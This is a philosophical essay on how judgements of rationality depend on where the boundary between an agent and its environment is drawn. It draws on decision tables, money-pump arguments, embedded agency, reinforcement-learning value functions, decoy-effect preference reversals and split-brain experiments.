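# Judging rationality when it is unclear what the agent is

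## What a judgement of rationality takes as given

In decision theory and much of philosophy, an agent is rational to the extent that its beliefs, aims and choices fit together. An agent is anything that people credit with beliefs, aims and choices and hold to standards of rationality. It is usually one human being, but it can also be a company, a government, an animal or a machine. Everything else in the situation is the agent's environment. The line between the two, called the agent boundary, also determines what counts as information coming in and what counts as action going out.

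Usually nobody mentions this line, because everybody would draw it in the same place. If a man bets his rent on a horse he expects to lose, his friends can call him foolish without first asking where he ends. The line is harder to draw when the members of a committee each reason well but together vote for something absurd, when a woman of forty undoes what she planned at twenty, or when two computers run the same program. In such cases people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who did it, and then it is unclear who or what is being called irrational.

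### The decision problem

A standard decision problem has five ingredients. The acts are the options open to the agent. The states are the ways the environment might be, so far as they affect how the acts turn out. Each act in each state leads to an outcome. The agent has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, about which state is the real one, and utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is the utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up:

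EU(*a*) = P(S₁) × U(*a* in S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(*a* in Sₙ)

A rational agent, on the orthodox view, picks an act for which this sum is highest. Bradley, in *Decision Problems* (2017), illustrates the rule with someone on the way to an appointment. If she walks she will be a little late. If she takes the bus she will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic, and she pays for a ticket either way. She thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely, and her utilities are these:

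| | Light traffic (0.5) | Heavy traffic (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 3 | 0 |
| Walk | 1 | 1 |

The expected value of taking the bus is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.5 and that of walking is 1, so she should take the bus. If her credence in heavy traffic rises above two thirds, she should walk instead.

These numbers mean little until we specify whose they are. Suppose her brother has heard a traffic report and his credence in heavy traffic is 0.8. Given that credence, the bus is worth only 0.6 and she ought to walk. But she never heard the report, so she is not irrational for boarding the bus. If she had heard it and ignored it, she might well be. The verdict therefore already depends on which information is inside the agent and which is outside.

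The utilities are hers as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines desirability as desirability according to the agent in question. There is also a mathematical reason for keeping to one agent, which is that utilities of this sort have no natural zero or unit. If we double all of the traveller's numbers and add 1, they still describe the same preferences. The bus row becomes 7 and 1, the walking row becomes 3 and 3, and the bus still has the higher expected utility, 4 to 3. Now suppose that the bus row came from her and the walking row from her brother. Rescaling his row alone is just as legitimate, since it doesn't change his preferences, but it raises walking from 1 to 3 and reverses the result. Without some way of comparing the two people's utilities, a table filled in by both of them does not determine which option is better.

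An agent's credences and utilities don't determine a choice without a list of available acts. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what should go on that list. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas a hiker's beliefs and desires settle whether she goes left or right at a junction. Roughly, an agent can do something if some variation in its beliefs and desires would produce a decision that brings it about. Flying is therefore not one of the hiker's options, and she shouldn't be called irrational for failing to fly, even if she would have enjoyed it.

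But to apply this test, we must already know which mental states are the agent's own. Schwarz asks whether, for a person with severe arachnophobia, wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation of her desires. If her fear is one of the attitudes the test allows to vary, touching the spider is an option she declines. If her fear is a fixed circumstance, like a locked door, she doesn't have that option and can't be criticised for not taking it.

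Leonard Savage, whose 1954 work set the pattern for modern decision theory, took the states to be the features of the world that lie outside the agent's control and determine what follows from each act. Traffic is a state for the traveller, but it is partly an act for an official who can close roads. The traveller's own habit of stopping at shop windows is harder to classify, because she can treat it as a fact to predict, like the traffic, or as something she will decide on the way. Savage also required the states to be causally and probabilistically independent of the act, so misclassifying the habit can invalidate the whole decision table.

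Richard Jeffrey, Savage's main rival on this point, dropped the division between acts and states. He regarded the human agent as part of nature and modelled acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so that choosing an act amounts to making a proposition true. But the credences in his theory still belong to an agent, and that agent can make only some propositions true.

Bradley argues that many different tables can properly represent one decision, and that the advice should not depend on which of them the decision maker happens to use. The tables he has in mind differ in how much detail they include, such as whether they list the weather or dust storms on Mars. He grades them by how well they serve the decision maker, given what that person cares about and can judge, so his argument applies only once the agent has been identified.

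### Coherence requirements and the money pump

Decision theorists mostly ask whether someone's attitudes are coherent, not whether her desires are good or her beliefs fit the evidence. A coherence requirement is a rule about how one agent's attitudes must fit together, for instance that an agent should not have contradictory beliefs or circular preferences.

In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern give an example about credences. Three friends are talking in 2018 about a planned Mars rover. The first is 40% confident that it will launch and 30% confident that it will land safely. The second is 90% confident of the launch and 60% confident of the landing. The third is 40% confident of the launch and 60% confident of the landing, which is a mistake whatever the evidence, because a rover that never launches cannot land. He shares his launch number with the first friend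 and his landing number with the second, and neither of them has made a mistake. His mistake is the combination, which can be criticised only because both numbers are his.

The best-known requirement on preferences is transitivity. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, should find C at least as good as A. Larry Temkin and others dispute this, arguing that different features may matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The usual reply is the money pump argument, which holds that someone with such preferences could be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the car they started with.

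Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap that gets her the thing she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again, $3 poorer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a believable example with three job offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salary difference is small and the higher salary when it is large. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can move her through all three jobs and back to the first, collecting $60.

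If she knows the three offers in advance, she can avoid this by looking ahead. She sees that accepting the second would lead her to accept the third and finish with A at a loss, so she takes C, which she prefers to A, and stops. Gustafsson grants this and changes the order of the offers. Now she holds A, and the exploiter first asks for a small payment to let her keep it and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so at the one before it she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her choice now is therefore between B and A minus a small payment, and since she prefers A to B by more than that, she pays. She would keep A for nothing if she refused all three offers, but she expects that if she refused to pay, she would then accept B.

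This argument is better than the simple version, and it depends more on there being one agent. Gustafsson holds the preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. He also requires that the victim know the whole set-up beforehand, since losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. Both conditions concern a single chooser who persists through the sequence.

If the three preferences belong to three different people, nobody is irrational. Suppose Carol holds A and prefers C; Ben holds C and prefers B; and Ann holds B and prefers A. A dealer makes the same three exchanges as before, in the same order and at 1 each, and again ends up 3 richer. But Carol, Ben and Ann have each paid 1 for something they wanted more than what they had, and none of them has circular preferences.

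One complaint about the trio still stands. Ann wanted what Carol had, Carol wanted what Ben had, and Ben wanted what Ann had, so they could have passed the goods round in a ring and kept their money. Whether their not doing so was a failure of rationality or just bad luck seems to depend on how the three were connected, which we can't learn from their individual preferences.

### Agents outside and inside their world

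The examples so far have had an agent that somebody could point to. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to argue that the formal theory of rational action assumes much more than that.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their formal example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI model. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the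 action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she is trying to affect, with no given line between the two. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts, and she can reason about herself and change herself. Her environment may contain copies of her, in which case it is unclear whether she controls one body or several.

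Alexei chooses well by finding the input with the best result, but for Emmy, which act she performs is one more fact about the world. This causes trouble even in a simple choice. Suppose an agent that cares only about money is offered $5 or $10, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so if it uses the ordinary formula for conditional probability to work out what would follow from taking the $5, it has to divide zero by zero.

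An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof that taking $5 would yield more than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the program could prove this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

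The mistake is easy to see from outside. But as Demski and Garrabrant observe in the part of their work that MIRI published online, anyone who sets up a decision problem and tries out different agents in it has already done most of the work of judging them, by dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder "with a hole for the agent".

How much follows from this? Not, I think it is fair to say on Emmy's behalf, that embedded agents have no boundary worth drawing. 

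People are physical parts of the world too, and they take the ten dollars without difficulty. Somehow they distinguish themselves from their surroundings well enough to choose. But in Emmy's situation, we can no longer assume that the description of the problem specifies where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

### Three kinds of boundary trouble

Sometimes an agent has a definite boundary, but nobody knows where it is. Suppose an online chess account plays cautiously for twenty moves and then launches an all-out attack that the cautious moves have made hopeless. If one person is playing, she has ruined her own plan, but if two people share the account and switched without conferring, each may have played sensibly in her own style. The login records would settle how many people played. Until someone checks them, a spectator can assign a credence to each possibility, as with any other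 uncertain fact.

In other cases, all the facts are known and several boundaries around the agent fit them equally well. Suppose a couple run a bakery. An observer can describe the bakery as one agent that buys flour and sets prices, or as two bakers who bargain with each other over both. The two descriptions may predict the same orders and prices, and if they do, more evidence will not settle which to use. Anyone who calls a decision irrational in such a case has to say which boundary the judgement assumes, or show that it holds for both.

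Sometimes no boundary picks out an agent whose rationality can be judged. When a crowd leaving a stadium jams one exit while another stands open, the crowd has no beliefs about the exits. For the people in the crush, as for Schwarz's falling passenger, what they want makes no difference to where they go. Someone may still call the jam irrational, but it is hard to find anything involved that has a choice and so could be irrational.

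It matters which of these problems we face, because someone who treats the bakery like the chess account will keep looking for a record that does not exist.

### Two opposed theses

One thesis is that every verdict of rationality needs a specified agent, because there is nothing to assess until someone says who the agent is. The traveller's table and the money pump both support it, as does Hedden in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. He points out that it is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its denial, but not for two agents to hold one belief each. The thesis is broader than Hedden's claim, however, which is about many requirements of rationality rather than all of them.

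Easwaran and Stern come close to the opposing thesis, that some standards of rationality apply without a specified agent. In their view, the pressure towards coherence comes from the purpose of credences, which is to guide action and get at the truth, and does not rest on any basic fact about who is the same agent as whom. It applies to any collection, whether of different people or of one person at different times, that shares something of value and can coordinate. Ann, Ben and Carol are then open to criticism if they pool their money and could have talked before they met the dealer, but not if they are strangers who came to the counter on different days.

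Even so, somebody has to pick out the collection before asking what it shares and whether it can coordinate, and a defender of the first thesis will reply that picking it out already specifies an agent. To answer, the other side needs a standard of rationality that is boundary-invariant, meaning that it gives the same result wherever we draw the agent's boundary. Truth is boundary-invariant, since the belief that the rover landed is true or false no matter who holds it, but it is not enough for rationality, since a true belief can be a lucky guess.

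## How moving the boundary changes the verdict

A machine at a recycling plant sorts glass bottles. Half the bottles are green and half are brown, and they arrive in random order. The machine's camera has a blurred lens, so its pictures of green and brown bottles look the same. The program that runs the machine can put each bottle in the green bin, in the brown bin, or on a tray for a worker to sort by hand. A bottle in the right bin earns the plant 1, and a bottle in the wrong bin earns nothing. A bottle on the tray earns 0.6, because the worker's time costs money. The program sends every bottle to the tray.

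If the lens belongs to the environment, the agent is the program, and its input is the murky picture. A guess then earns 0.5 on average and the tray earns 0.6, so the program can't do better than the tray. If the lens belongs to the agent, the agent is the whole machine, and its input is the light coming off the bottle, which differs between green and brown glass. The best policy, meaning the best rule for how to act on each possible observation, then puts every bottle in the right bin and earns 1 each time.

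| | Lens in the environment | Lens in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Murky picture | Light from the bottle |
| Average earnings | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best possible with that input | 0.6 | 1 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.4 |

The machine does the same thing and earns the same amount in both columns. The verdict changes because the boundary determines what information the agent has, and so what we compare the agent with.

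It may seem unfair to blame the machine for its lens. By Schwarz's test, sorting by colour was not one of the machine's options, because no change in the program's aims or estimates would bring it about. If we compare the machine only with policies it could carry out through that lens, the tray is the best choice under both boundaries. This repair is sensible, but it requires us to decide which of the machine's limits to excuse. We can excuse the lens and still criticise a program that guesses, but if we also excuse the program, on the ground that the machine can't help running its code, we can never criticise the machine.

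### Pre-processing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. In its standard theory, each action earns a reward and moves the environment from one state to another. Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q\* in each state.

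*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) argues that Q\* isn't well defined until someone has drawn the agent boundary, although classical results in the field treat it as well defined. For example, when a program learns to play a video game, engineers usually shrink the high-resolution screen image to save computation, and a neural network then estimates Q\* from the smaller image. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as the first step of the agent's own processing. The software runs the same way under either description. But two screens that differ in some fine detail may shrink to the same image, so the two descriptions have different states and, in general, different Q\*.

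Jiang's smallest example has two contexts, A and B, which come up equally often. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learning algorithm has a single candidate prediction, that the reward is 0.5 in either context. The boundary can be drawn in two places, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Under one boundary, A and B are two states of the environment, and the agent fails to distinguish them. Under the other, the environment has only one state, in which the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

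The usual performance guarantee assumes that the true Q\* is among the algorithm's candidates. If there is one state, it is, because the action really does pay 0.5 on average. If there are two states, the true values are 1 and 0, and the candidate is wrong about both. A more forgiving theorem allows for such errors. It guarantees that the policy the algorithm learns will earn, on average, at least

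v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

v\* is what an optimal policy earns, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it is 1 when there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0. ε_approx is the average squared gap between the true values and the nearest candidate. With one state, the gap is 0, so the guarantee is 0.5, which is what the policy earns. With two states, the candidate is off by 0.5 in each state, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. This guarantee is uninformative because rewards in this problem are never negative.

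Jiang grants that nobody loses anything here, because an agent with one available action cannot choose badly. The example concerns what a theorem can guarantee about an algorithm. Unlike this example, another of Jiang's cases shows that the boundary can change which behaviour is best. Here is a version with numbers added.

An agent must go through the left door or the right door. Each door has a lamp, a red button and a blue button behind it. Pressing the button that matches the lamp earns a reward of 1, and pressing the other earns nothing. The lamp is red 90% of the time behind the left door and half the time behind the right door. The agent's camera records only black and white. The agent goes through the right door, presses the red button, and earns an average reward of 0.5.

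Moving the boundary changes which act we criticise and how severely. If the camera belongs to the environment, the agent cannot see the lamp's colour, and its best policy is to go left and press red, which earns 0.9. Its mistake was to take the wrong door, which reduced its earnings by 0.4. If the camera belongs to the agent, the lamp's colour is part of the input, and the best policy is to match it. That earns 1 behind either door, so the choice of door was harmless. The mistake was to press red when the lamp was blue, which reduced its earnings by 0.5.

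This matters when one system learns by imitating another. An expert that sees colours has no reason to prefer the left door, so a colour-blind learner that copies it may learn nothing useful about doors. Jiang raises this concern about a common way of training game-playing networks, in which a network that sees only the screen imitates a planning program that can copy the game's entire memory and restart from it. That memory includes the state of the random number generator, so the planner can in effect find out the results of random events in advance.

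Taken to the limit, this gives what Jiang calls "boundary 0". We can describe any chance event as the fixed result of a random number drawn at the start and hidden in the initial state. Under that description, nothing random happens later, and the optimal policy is that of someone who knows in advance how every chance event will turn out. By that standard, a woman who refuses to stake her house on a coin toss has chosen badly whenever the coin would have fallen her way. People who say this with hindsight don't usually mean that she was irrational.

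### A standard that stays the same

Some quantities don't depend on where we draw the boundary. One is the average reward a fixed policy earns from the usual starting point, since we can measure it by running the policy many times and taking the mean. The sorting machine earns 0.6 whether we count the lens as part of the agent or part of the environment. But to reach a verdict we have to compare that reward with something, and the usual comparison, v\*, does depend on the boundary.

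Jiang proposes changing the comparison. The proposal applies to algorithms that choose among a fixed stock of candidate functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of situation and action. For any recorded event, a given candidate assigns the same number whether we describe the situation as a large screen or a small picture. A theorem is therefore boundary-invariant if its assumptions and benchmark refer to situations only through these numbers, averaged over data that could arise from running the policies in question. Jiang admits that this condition is a guideline and not perfectly rigorous. It is also easy to break by accident, since using a function from outside the stock that picks out one particular state, or averaging over a single state, would make the theorem depend on the boundary again.

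For one-off choices like the two-context example, the analysis needs three conditions:

- If two candidates differ substantially under some policy that the algorithm might adopt, they must also differ substantially on the data. The constant C limits how much larger the difference under the policy can be.
- Some candidate, *f*\*, must predict the right reward on average under every such policy.
- On the data, the squared error of any other candidate must exceed that of *f*\* by exactly the average squared distance between the two.

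Jiang shows that the method can fail without the last condition. Suppose contexts A and B both pay 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average. The other predicts 0.6 in both, which is wrong on average. The first has a mean squared error of 0.25 and the second only 0.01, so an algorithm that minimises squared error picks the second, however much data it has.

When all the conditions hold, the learned policy earns at least what the policy based on *f*\* earns, minus 2√(Cε), so the guarantee no longer includes a term for approximation error. In the two-context example, the prediction of 0.5 is right on average under both descriptions, so the guarantee is 0.5 under both.

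Jiang extends the result to sequences of choices, using an algorithm called fitted Q-iteration. In each round it fits a new candidate to the observed rewards plus the previous candidate's estimate of what will follow. If the stock always contains a suitable candidate for the next round, then after *k* rounds the learned policy falls short of the benchmark by at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (√(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γᵏV_max)

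where γ, a number below 1, is the weight on rewards one step later, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The second part of the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The analysis behind these results requires only that predictions be right on average, so it counts the prediction of 0.5 as valid even though that prediction is wrong in both A and B. It gives up the idea that each state has a true value, and so it cannot show that a particular act in a particular situation was wrong. Most everyday judgements of rationality are about particular acts, such as whether the traveller should have boarded this bus this morning.

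The benchmark is also easy to meet if the algorithm's candidates are poor, because it is the best that any policy based on those candidates can earn. The set of candidates has to be fixed beforehand. In the sorting plant, using this benchmark means comparing the machine with all the policies that ignore colour. The comparison depends on whether the lens has to stay, not on whether we call it part of the agent.

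This partly answers the claim that every verdict of rationality needs a specified agent. We can leave open whether the pre-processing is part of the agent, provided we have said what the learner can represent. The answer is only partial because saying what the learner can represent already specifies a good deal about the agent.

Jiang does not advise everyone to give up analyses that depend on a boundary, since they make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with. But those assumptions can be impossible to check. For example, an enormous number of contexts might each appear at most once, with rewards of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise. Each reward might be decided by a coin toss when the context appears, or each context might have a fixed reward that somebody chose in advance by a coin toss. The data look the same either way, but the candidate that predicts 0.5 everywhere is exactly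 right in the first case and wrong about every context in the second. Seeing one context several times would distinguish the two cases, but what counts as the same context depends on where the boundary is.

### A boundary inside one person

A critic might say that moving the boundary just changes the subject. The program and the machine that contains it are different things, so it is no surprise that one makes good use of its input and the other doesn't. This objection is partly right, but people who ask whether "the machine" is choosing well have often not noticed that they need to say which of the two they mean. The objection is harder to make when the agent's outer boundary stays fixed and a boundary inside it moves.

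In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who is choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant and slightly prefers the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always thought less tasty than Xi'an noodles. She doesn't want the Lanzhou noodles, but they act as a decoy, and she is now drawn to the Xi'an noodles. Her switch appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a coherence requirement that says adding an option should never reverse someone's preference between two others.

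Psychologists have produced this effect many times. In an experiment by Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, and a third gamble. The first two are worth about the same on average. The third was sometimes a 78% chance of $10, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the first, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects. In about a fifth of the paired choices, people switched between the first two gambles when the third changed, each time picking the one that was clearly better than the third.

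*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) argues that people can produce such results by maximising value, although many researchers took them as proof that people don't. Its simplest argument assumes that the diner has no idea how much she will enjoy any of the three dishes, so all six possible rankings are equally likely. The Xi'an noodles beat the eggplant in three of the six, so the probability that she will prefer them is 1/2. She then observes that the Xi'an noodles beat the Lanzhou noodles. Three rankings remain, and the Xi'an noodles beat the eggplant in two of them. Comparing the Xi'an noodles with a dish she won't order has therefore raised the probability that she will prefer them to the eggplant to 2/3.

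The full model applies the same idea to gambles. The chooser roughly calculates what each gamble is worth and also compares the gambles to see which have the higher probability and which the higher prize. Both the calculation and the comparisons can contain errors, and the chooser picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both. In simulations, the reversals disappear when the calculation is perfectly accurate. When it is noisy, a chooser who also uses the comparisons shows reversals because of them, but earns more than one who relies on the calculation alone.

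In Aronowitz's reading of this model, which she calls structural, the diner has a stable and orderly ranking of dishes. The part of the diner that decides has only noisy access to that ranking, so it has to estimate her preferences.

The rival reading draws on Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*. Frank Ramsey described a degree of belief as, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it. Icard instead ties it to something internal, a person's mental model of the world, which generates possible events. Her credence in an event corresponds to how often the model would produce it. Aronowitz explains the idea with a Galton box, a board of pegs through which balls fall into slots and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from that curve, but the curve isn't written down anywhere in the box.

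Icard's proposal is about credences, and Aronowitz extends it to preferences. In her dispositional model, the equations are the same as in the structural one, and so are all the choices. But the diner's preference is now her tendency to come up with one ordering or another when she considers the menu. The orderly ranking is an abstraction, like the bell curve. Aronowitz then applies three standards of rationality to the two models:

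| Standard | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No, or the standard does not apply |
| The part of her that decides does the best it can with what it has access to | Yes | No |
| Her choices always reflect her preferences | No | Yes |

The noise plays the same role here as the blurred lens. If the noise lies between the diner and her preferences, she is choosing well with poor information about what she prefers. If it is part of her preferences, they are disorderly, but she acts on them faithfully.

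### Whether evidence can settle it

Aronowitz argues that it is hard even to imagine what would decide between the two models. Decision theory offers little help, because its arguments are about what an agent would do, regardless of how it works inside. For example, a Dutch book argument shows that someone with incoherent credences would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The argument applies to anyone who would take the bets, whatever mechanism leads them to take them.

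If we instead favoured whichever model brings people closer to the ideal, we would have to decide whether it is more rational to have preferences that agree with one another or to make choices that agree with one's preferences, and there is no obvious way to weigh the two. Even if there were, psychologists disagree about how rational people are, and always favouring the model that makes people look more rational would settle that question in advance. This part of the argument seems right. Some philosophers hold that we can't interpret anyone without assuming a good deal of rationality, but that doesn't help us choose a model either, since each makes the diner rational by some standard.

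Brain research looks more promising. Aronowitz concedes that if scientists found a tidy ranking of dishes explicitly stored in the brain, the dispositional model would be needlessly complicated. But failing to find one would not refute the structural model, because a ranking might be present only implicitly, and decision theory doesn't specify what a stored preference would look like. Simplicity helps us choose between the models at the extremes. If someone's choices are very erratic, the structural model needs a tiny decider that learns almost nothing about a vast hidden ranking. If someone is nearly always consistent, describing her dispositions adds little to saying that she has a ranking. Aronowitz thinks most people are somewhere in between.

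The claim that data cannot decide is partly true by construction. Two models with the same equations predict the same choices, so any experiment on choices tests them together. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that the decoy effect persists when the choice has consequences but vanishes when one option is worth much more than the other. That fits noisy evaluation, whichever part of the person the noise belongs to. There is also evidence against the equations. They predict that when the third option is unavailable but better than one of the others, people will turn away from the option it beats. Howes and colleagues report one study in which people did so and others in which many people did the reverse. The contrary results count equally against both readings.

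Data can still make one reading harder to defend. As Aronowitz points out, the structural model fits best when repeated sampling makes people converge on a fixed ranking. Suppose the restaurant runs out of Lanzhou noodles and the diner sees the original two-item menu again. If the decoy taught her something about her own fixed tastes, and she remembers it, she should keep choosing the Xi'an noodles, but if her preference depends on the menu, she should return to the eggplant. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, model preferences that depend on context. In their model, people store no fixed values. They remember which options were acceptable in which situations, and rely most on memories of menus that overlap with the present one. If the diner switched back and forth for years, one could still insist that she has a fixed ranking and keeps forgetting what she learns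 about it, but this would become increasingly hard to believe.

Researchers can also ask people which pattern they stand by. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants whether they wanted rules such as the independence of irrelevant alternatives to make choices for them. Participants said yes about 85% of the time, compared with about 10% for rules that reversed the standard ones. They then chose between lotteries and saw where their choices had broken a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Across six rules, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

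The average hides differences between the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to see whether people were more willing to revise their choices to follow a standard rule than to follow its reverse. They found robust evidence of this only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their new experiment on the second rule, with 451 people, confirmed the original findings, but with smaller effects.

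This is some reason to regard the orderly ranking as the diner's real preference, since the independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that decoys lead people to break. She would probably defend that ranking, too. But this reason isn't conclusive, because she may form the ranking only when somebody asks her to reflect, and wanting her choices to follow a rule is different from already having preferences that satisfy it. A later correction also doesn't show that the earlier choice was irrational. In the model of Howes and colleagues, a diner who looks at both menus side by side can use the information from the decoy for both choices, so she should now choose the Xi'an noodles from either menu.

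Aronowitz's argument therefore holds up if it means that records of choices alone can't settle what the diner's preferences are. Evidence can tell us more about them if we also have some view of what we want the notion of a preference for. Aronowitz also expects an answer to come from partly normative standards, such as standards for efficiency or for how an agent should learn. Icard is more permissive, and presents sampling propensities as one useful kind of subjective probability among others. If there are likewise several useful kinds of preference, the diner has both a ranking and a disposition, and anyone who calls her irrational should say which one she has failed to live up to.

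### Agency relative to a frame

So far the existence of an agent has not been in doubt. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices that the observer brings. They start from an account of agency by Barandiaran and others, on which an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt what it does in pursuit of them. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without a prior commitment. A frame is the set of four commitments that we need:

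- an agent boundary;
- a reference point, such as a choice of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones;
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

One example of the boundary problem comes from Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may use it so that it becomes part of how she acts and perceives, and we can draw the boundary at her hand or at the tip of the stick. We also need a principle about goals, because we can describe anything with an output as pursuing one. On a generous reading, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. It can be just as unclear whether a system adapts. A program that follows a fixed table of responses adapts constantly in the sense that it does different things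 in different situations, but never adapts in the sense that it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show that the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete without a frame of reference, just as "how fast is it moving?" is. The answer need not change with every frame. A bird looking for food might count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously use. They say that goals depend on the frame in nearly all cases, but claim only that the source of action does in some cases.

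Abel and colleagues also describe the commitments as arbitrary. The examples support this if "arbitrary" means that the physical facts about a system don't determine a frame by themselves, but not if it means that there is never a good reason to choose one frame over another. A passenger's speed can be measured relative to the train or to the ground, but a passenger who wants to know when she will arrive has good reason to use the ground. Abel and colleagues seem to allow for such reasons, since they ask which principles for selecting frames are defensible. They suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate, following Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

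The sorting machine shows how a purpose can give a reason for drawing the boundary in a particular place. An engineer who can rewrite the program but can't replace the lens should count the lens as environment, and will find nothing to improve. The plant's owner, who is deciding whether to buy a new lens, should count it as part of the machine, because the 0.4 lost on each bottle is what a clear lens would be worth. The engineer and the owner can agree about everything, including each other's verdicts. Purposes also rule out some frames. Boundary 0 is no use for advising a gambler, who can't act on the fall of a coin before it lands. A frame that counts the machine's whole program as environment is no use to the engineer, because it leaves no choices to assess.

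A purpose is itself a commitment that the observer brings, but other people can ask what it is and check whether the frame serves it, which they couldn't do if the choice were arbitrary. Considering the observer's purpose also helps with the diner, up to a point. A waiter who wants to predict her order needs to know her disposition, including its sensitivity to the menu. A friend who is ordering for her and wants her to enjoy the meal might do better to work out her underlying ranking. But someone who asks only whether her switch was irrational has not given a purpose that favours either the disposition or the ranking.

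## When it is unclear whether there is one agent or several

Hedden considers cases in which it is unclear how many agents there are. He starts from the requirement not to have contradictory beliefs. Two people who disagree don't violate this requirement, so we can't apply it until we know whether the conflicting beliefs belong to one agent. Hedden has argued elsewhere that rationality concerns only a person as she is at one moment. On that view, we don't need to determine whether someone is the same person over time, but we still need to know how many agents there are at a given moment.

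Hedden argues that it is sometimes unclear whether there is one agent or more than one. He considers criteria for deciding and rejects them. He concludes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought, and that our purposes determine which ones are worth attending to. His argument requires cases where the number of agents remains unclear even when the facts are known, as with the bakery but not the chess account. People with split brains are the best-studied candidates.

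### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and largely controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture to one side of where a patient is looking, too briefly for the patient's eyes to move, only one hemisphere receives it directly.

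In the classic experiments, which began in the 1960s, patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and had no idea why he had drawn it. In another test, a digit appeared on his left and he guessed aloud what it was. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like two agents playing a guessing game, but it could also be one agent who knew the number, had trouble saying it, and used his hand as a prompt.

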